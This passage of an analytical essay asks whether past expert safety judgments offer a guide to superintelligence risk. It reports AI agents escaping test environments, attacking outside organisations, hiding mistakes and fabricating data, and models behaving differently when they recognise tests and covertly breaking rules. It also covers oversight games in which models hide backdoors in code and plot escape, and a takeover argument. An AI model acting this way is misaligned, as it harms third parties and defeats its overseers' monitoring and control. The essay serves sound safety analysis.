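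Experts are also more worried now. Even the lowest figure in the forecasting table, 0.08%, is more than 260 times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, although his limit was for the end of the world and neither figure comes from a calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller never gave a probability of ignition, but others could check their argument line by line. No agreed argument supports the many probabilities in the AI surveys.

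The physicists also knew which measurement would help most, and Oak Ridge later made it. The biologists could break the scenario they feared into steps and test several of them on volunteers and mice. Part of the dispute about superintelligence could be tested too. If AI companies reported how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models improve, as Chan and colleagues propose, outsiders could check whether automation was speeding up progress.

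It is much harder to test whether people could control a superintelligence. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every safety test. An optimist will conclude that the training worked, while a pessimist will answer that a sufficiently capable model might recognise the tests and behave well until it no longer had to. Both expected the model to pass, so the tests can't settle their disagreement. Similarly, a year without illness couldn't settle whether recombinant DNA was harmless or the rules had worked.

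Biologists made progress by trying to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ and failing. AI researchers can train a model to misbehave in secret and check whether their methods expose it. But K-12 was the strain that laboratories used, whereas any model available for such a test is weaker than superintelligence. The result would apply to superintelligence only if much more capable systems failed in similar ways, which is one of the main points experts disagree on.

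## Does superintelligence resemble the judgments that held up, those that failed, or neither?

Today's AI models share some features with the technologies whose safety judgments held up and some with those whose judgments failed. The feature that best separated the two groups was whether experts could assume the worst about a technology and still show that people would be safe. Nobody can do this for superintelligence. Some researchers nevertheless expect the alarm to fade as it did for recombinant DNA. Others think AI companies' assurances resemble the assurances that British beef was safe. Still others think a system able to outwit its testers is unlike anything in either group.

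### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reassuring answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

Their forecast depends on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. A company can train a new model in months, but a hospital has to buy software that uses it, retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and find out where it fails. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products", since a high test score doesn't show that a model will be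 useful.

If dangerous uses spread this slowly, people will have time to notice each harm and respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control, for example by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of trouble instead of just one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, summarizes them as thinking that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

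Experience gives this view some support. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and no known disaster followed. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended releasing AI in steps, a practice called iterative deployment. He argued that releasing gradually stronger systems, rather than making a single leap to a very powerful one, lets society adapt and lets developers correct their mistakes.

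The steps now include checks before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In September 2026 the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. As with the Brazil-nut soybean, the developer found the problem and dropped the product before customers could buy it.

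The main reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any previous technology.

Slow adoption also does not protect against accidents in the developer's own laboratory. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new model, but the company that trained it can start using it the day training ends. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during this kind of internal use.

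### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody had told them to. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into outside organisations or tried to, hid their mistakes, made up data, or moved files onto the open internet without permission. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems escaped test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

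The background to the July attack looks a lot like that of the judgments that failed. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. A company with a great deal of money at stake was hurriedly judging the safety of its own product.

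Feynman's argument about the shuttle's eroded seals applies here too. Test environments are not supposed to leak at all, so the limited damage from the 2026 escapes is weak evidence of how much damage the next one would do.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the companies tell them. OpenAI has published figures for how well its successive models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress, but the figures come from the company's internal code and nobody else can verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

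In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company publicly said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their safety concerns. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers believe these reasons were a pretext. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about speaking up, much as Pusztai's suspension did among biologists.

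Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which he said had very bad security and sloppy training practices. If so, better practice would fix much of it. However, given the disclosures by three of OpenAI's competitors, carelessness at one company doesn't fully explain the trouble.

A better reply is that the companies reacted. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after another model in training got limited access to the internet. It has since built a control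 system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. By contrast, British ministers kept insisting that beef was safe even after a cat caught a disease similar to mad cow disease.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay of 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Alignment means getting an AI to act as people intend. His warning makes the comparison with the failures imperfect, because Southwood's group and Lovelock told people not to worry. But even if its chief scientist publishes such warnings, a company that continues to train stronger models is still judging the risk acceptable.

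### Systems that may recognise a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that past technologies are a poor guide. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI's aims into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well.
2. Many different aims would produce the same good performance in training, so developers can't tell which ones they got.
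3. A much more capable system will have options that it never had in training, and its aims may then lead it somewhere nobody wanted. Evolution favoured ancestors who had more children, yet their descendants invented contraception.
4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
5. The first failure with a superintelligence would be the last, so developers could not learn from it.

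They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Pachocki is far less pessimistic but accepts much of the first two steps. One section of his *An Alien Mind* (2026) is titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家* reports that he thinks there is no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises, meaning how a system will act in situations unlike its training, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI. The physicists of 1945, by contrast, had a good theory of why nitrogen fusion would be rare, even though they had not measured how readily nitrogen fuses.

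A second difference is that an AI may behave differently because somebody is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 by showing models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance.

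There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered its reasoning to remove such thoughts, it broke the rules more often. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

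None of the earlier judgments had this problem. Being observed did not change how nitrogen nuclei reacted or how well K-12 survived in the gut.

Researchers have tried to get around the problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model that writes down a plan to cheat is easy to catch. 华尔街见闻 reports that OpenAI has been less able to rely on this method since GPT-6 Astra appeared.

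Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares mostly attack steps 3 and 5. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that an AI with slightly wrong aims need not be a catastrophe, and that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in many situations and retrain it when it goes wrong. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities and that the book does little to show one will happen. If abilities grow gradually, developers will see many smaller failures first and can use each generation of AI to help check the next.

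Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even gradual progress eventually reaches a system too capable to correct, and that developers will then be relying on their methods for the first time with such a system. The Bravo planners also had data from smaller explosions, and they extrapolated from it wrongly. This is a good reason to distrust evidence from weaker systems, but it doesn't show that nearly every superintelligence would kill everyone, because a method that nobody has tested at full scale might still work.

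### Can anyone calculate a "Compton constant"?

The Compton constant, the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, is one attempt to apply the approach used in 1945. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it before they build a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*.

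The name "Compton constant" refers to Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, a figure that has changed in retellings. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a news article about the proposal, gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the constant, gives it as three in 100,000, though it calls the story apocryphal.

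The paper's method is more interesting than its name. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how often a weaker AI could successfully supervise a stronger one, so they had language models play four games. One side, the Guard, tried to keep control, and the other, called Houdini, tried to get around it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is telling the truth.
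- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company plots its escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

They gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, to estimate what would happen when Houdini is much more capable than the Guard.

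They also considered supervision in stages, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 800 points when both sides are equally capable, and Houdini is 800 points more capable overall. With a single stage, the Guard wins half the time. With four stages of 200 points, each Guard has a 600-point advantage and wins about 97% of the time, so all four succeed about 88% of the time.

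Supervising in stages can also lower the chance of success. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one jump of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two jumps of 200 both succeed only 6% of the time. The approach therefore depends on whether supervising an AI is easier than deceiving the supervisor, and nobody knows whether that is true for superintelligence.

For a Houdini 400 points more capable than the first Guard, the estimated success rates with the best number of stages were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark found a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That number may come from the failure rates in the other three games, which range from 86% to 91%.

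These are rates at which chatbots lose games, and several inputs are missing before they could become a Compton constant:

- Nobody knows how capable a superintelligence would be on this scale. The general ratings come from people comparing chatbots' answers, and the fitted lines may not continue far beyond the models in the study.
- Nobody knows whether it would try to escape. In the games, the researchers told the models to.
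- Nobody knows how real defences would perform. In Wargames an escape happens when the narrator decides that it has.
- Nobody knows whether one failed stage would make the next failure more likely.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. The second is the least serious, because they could assume that every superintelligence tries to escape and still get a useful upper limit on the risk. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took the same worst-case approach to nitrogen fusion. But physics limited their worst case, and there is no similar limit on how clever an escape plan might be.

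A single probability wouldn't be enough if the risk recurs. With a 1% chance of losing control each month, the chance of keeping it falls to 50% after 69 months, a little under six years. With a 10% monthly chance, it falls to 50% in less than seven months. A company that published its estimate would at least have to state its assumptions, which others could then dispute. It would also need to allow for mistakes in its argument.

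### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, deliberately recalling the 1975 meeting there. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and another is that systems that improve themselves should be under strict controls.

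The 1975 rules were much more specific, and the NIH made them a condition of its grants. AI companies pay for their own research, so no funder could do the same in 2017. If the employees' account of the hurried tests is right, the principle about cutting corners seems to have had little effect at OpenAI.

Grace asked in 2015 whether the first Asilomar conference resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She looked at features that make such efforts seem unlikely to succeed, such as a new kind of problem, little support from eminent scientists and a danger many years away.

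The danger in 1975 was new, but Grace thought AI was even less familiar. Doctors would probably have handled an artificial germ with gloves, quarantine and hospital beds, as they do natural ones, but nobody has a ready policy for government by machines. The biologists also had more support from leading scientists than people worried about AI did in 2015, when AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk. In both cases, people had to rely on speculative reasoning across several fields.

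The comparison has become closer since then. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist now warn about AI, and many insiders see the danger as nearer than they did. Grace counted action as early if it began at least fifteen years before the expected event. MIRI, which published her study, summarised the dangers discussed at Asilomar as "relatively immediate, rather than long-term", and many insiders now talk about AI in the same terms.

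Nature produces many harmless microbes and very few extremely dangerous ones, but Grace pointed out that a new way of making microbes might not follow the same pattern. Similarly, the harmlessness of many chatbots may be only weak evidence about the safety of systems that developers train differently or give much more freedom to act.

AI also has no equivalent of K-12, a feeble strain of bacteria with which biologists could do most of what they wanted. AI companies instead compete to sell the most capable model they can make.

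The closest parallel to Asilomar's graded rules is a proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published in late 2026. They want common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which people would raise as they became more confident in safety methods. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand.

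This resembles the ten-litre limit on cultures, which the biologists dropped once they had evidence. Ten litres is easy to measure, but OpenAI proposes to set its limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

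### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a claim, such as "this reactor will not release dangerous radiation in normal use", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them too, because developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

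In a safety case, experts have to state which harm they are ruling out, in which use and on what evidence. That would have helped with beef, because readers could have seen how much of the argument depended on scrapie. But writing a safety case can also become a formality. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, yet in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

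On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

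The documents would have to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training must stop. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 describes how OpenAI would review the documents. A colleague outside the writing team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

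The dissent report resembles the second team that Ord and colleagues recommended. It would have been useful at Bikini, where somebody might have questioned the missing debris more closely. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and at least some of them are also responsible for its research schedule.

By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. It acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also uses several layers of protection, which helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. A model that could deceive its developers might both pass its alignment tests and write innocent-looking reasoning for the monitors, so one flaw would defeat two layers. Containment doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it failed in July.

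Outsiders now have a role as well. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to check four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to try.
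3. It has not tried while employees were using it.
4. If it planned to, monitors could detect the reasoning.

This is the most promising method to borrow from the earlier cases, because it breaks a vague fear into steps that somebody can check, as biologists did with the route from laboratory to epidemic. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, although it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz also points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and thinks this arrangement falls short.

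Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, a safety case for superintelligence would also depend on the methods working on a system much more capable than any they have worked on before, and nobody has evidence that they would.

### The eight features applied to superintelligence

The comparison of six past judgments used eight features that people credit for success. Superintelligence clearly has none of them:

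| Feature | Superintelligence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism for the harm | Disputed | Yudkowsky and Soares describe one, but critics reject several of its steps |
| Large margin under pessimistic assumptions | Lacks it | Nothing limits how capable or hostile the system might be |
| Natural precedent | Lacks it | No close match exists |
| Small, reversible trials | Disputed | Developers can test weaker models, which may not behave like stronger ones |
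| Short latency | Disputed | Some failures show at once, but a system might hide others |
| Critics with access to the evidence | Disputed | Outside teams have limited access at OpenAI |
| Experts without a stake | Disputed | Many critics have none, but those who know the newest models best work for the companies |
| Narrow claim | Lacks it | Companies make narrow claims about single models, and nobody has made one about superintelligence |

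The 2026 incidents somewhat strengthen the case for a mechanism. Several AIs broke out of tests and attacked others without instructions, which sceptics could previously say had never happened. None is known to have kept control of anything for long or resisted a determined attempt to stop it, so the later steps towards a catastrophe remain hypothetical.

Pessimists cite humans as a natural precedent for superintelligence, because the most intelligent species drove many others to extinction without hating them. Optimists prefer Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity. Both comparisons are at least as loose as the one between BSE and scrapie, because electricity has no aims and humans were never under another species' control.

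Superintelligence is unusual in that the hazard itself might affect how long the harm takes to appear. Unlike cattle with BSE, which could not delay their symptoms, a system that recognised its tests might hide its aims for years, so a long safe record would be less reassuring than it was for recombinant DNA. The evidence from incidents so far is mixed. Investigators found them, but several companies learned only afterwards that their systems had attacked someone.

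The missing margin matters most because it was the only feature that fitted all six past cases. Researchers have tried to create one for weaker models. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that a capable model was trying to sneak faults into code, and tested whether a weaker, trusted model with a little human help could catch it. This approach can provide reassurance when the suspect model is only somewhat more capable than its supervisors. A superintelligence trying to do the same would be better than people at every relevant task, and no one has shown that any precautions would hold against it.

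Anyone who declared superintelligence safe today would have to guess that the most important unknown will turn out well, as the experts did with Bravo, BSE and CFCs. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it will turn out badly. That is a sensible way to choose precautions, but it can't justify their near-certainty that everyone would die.
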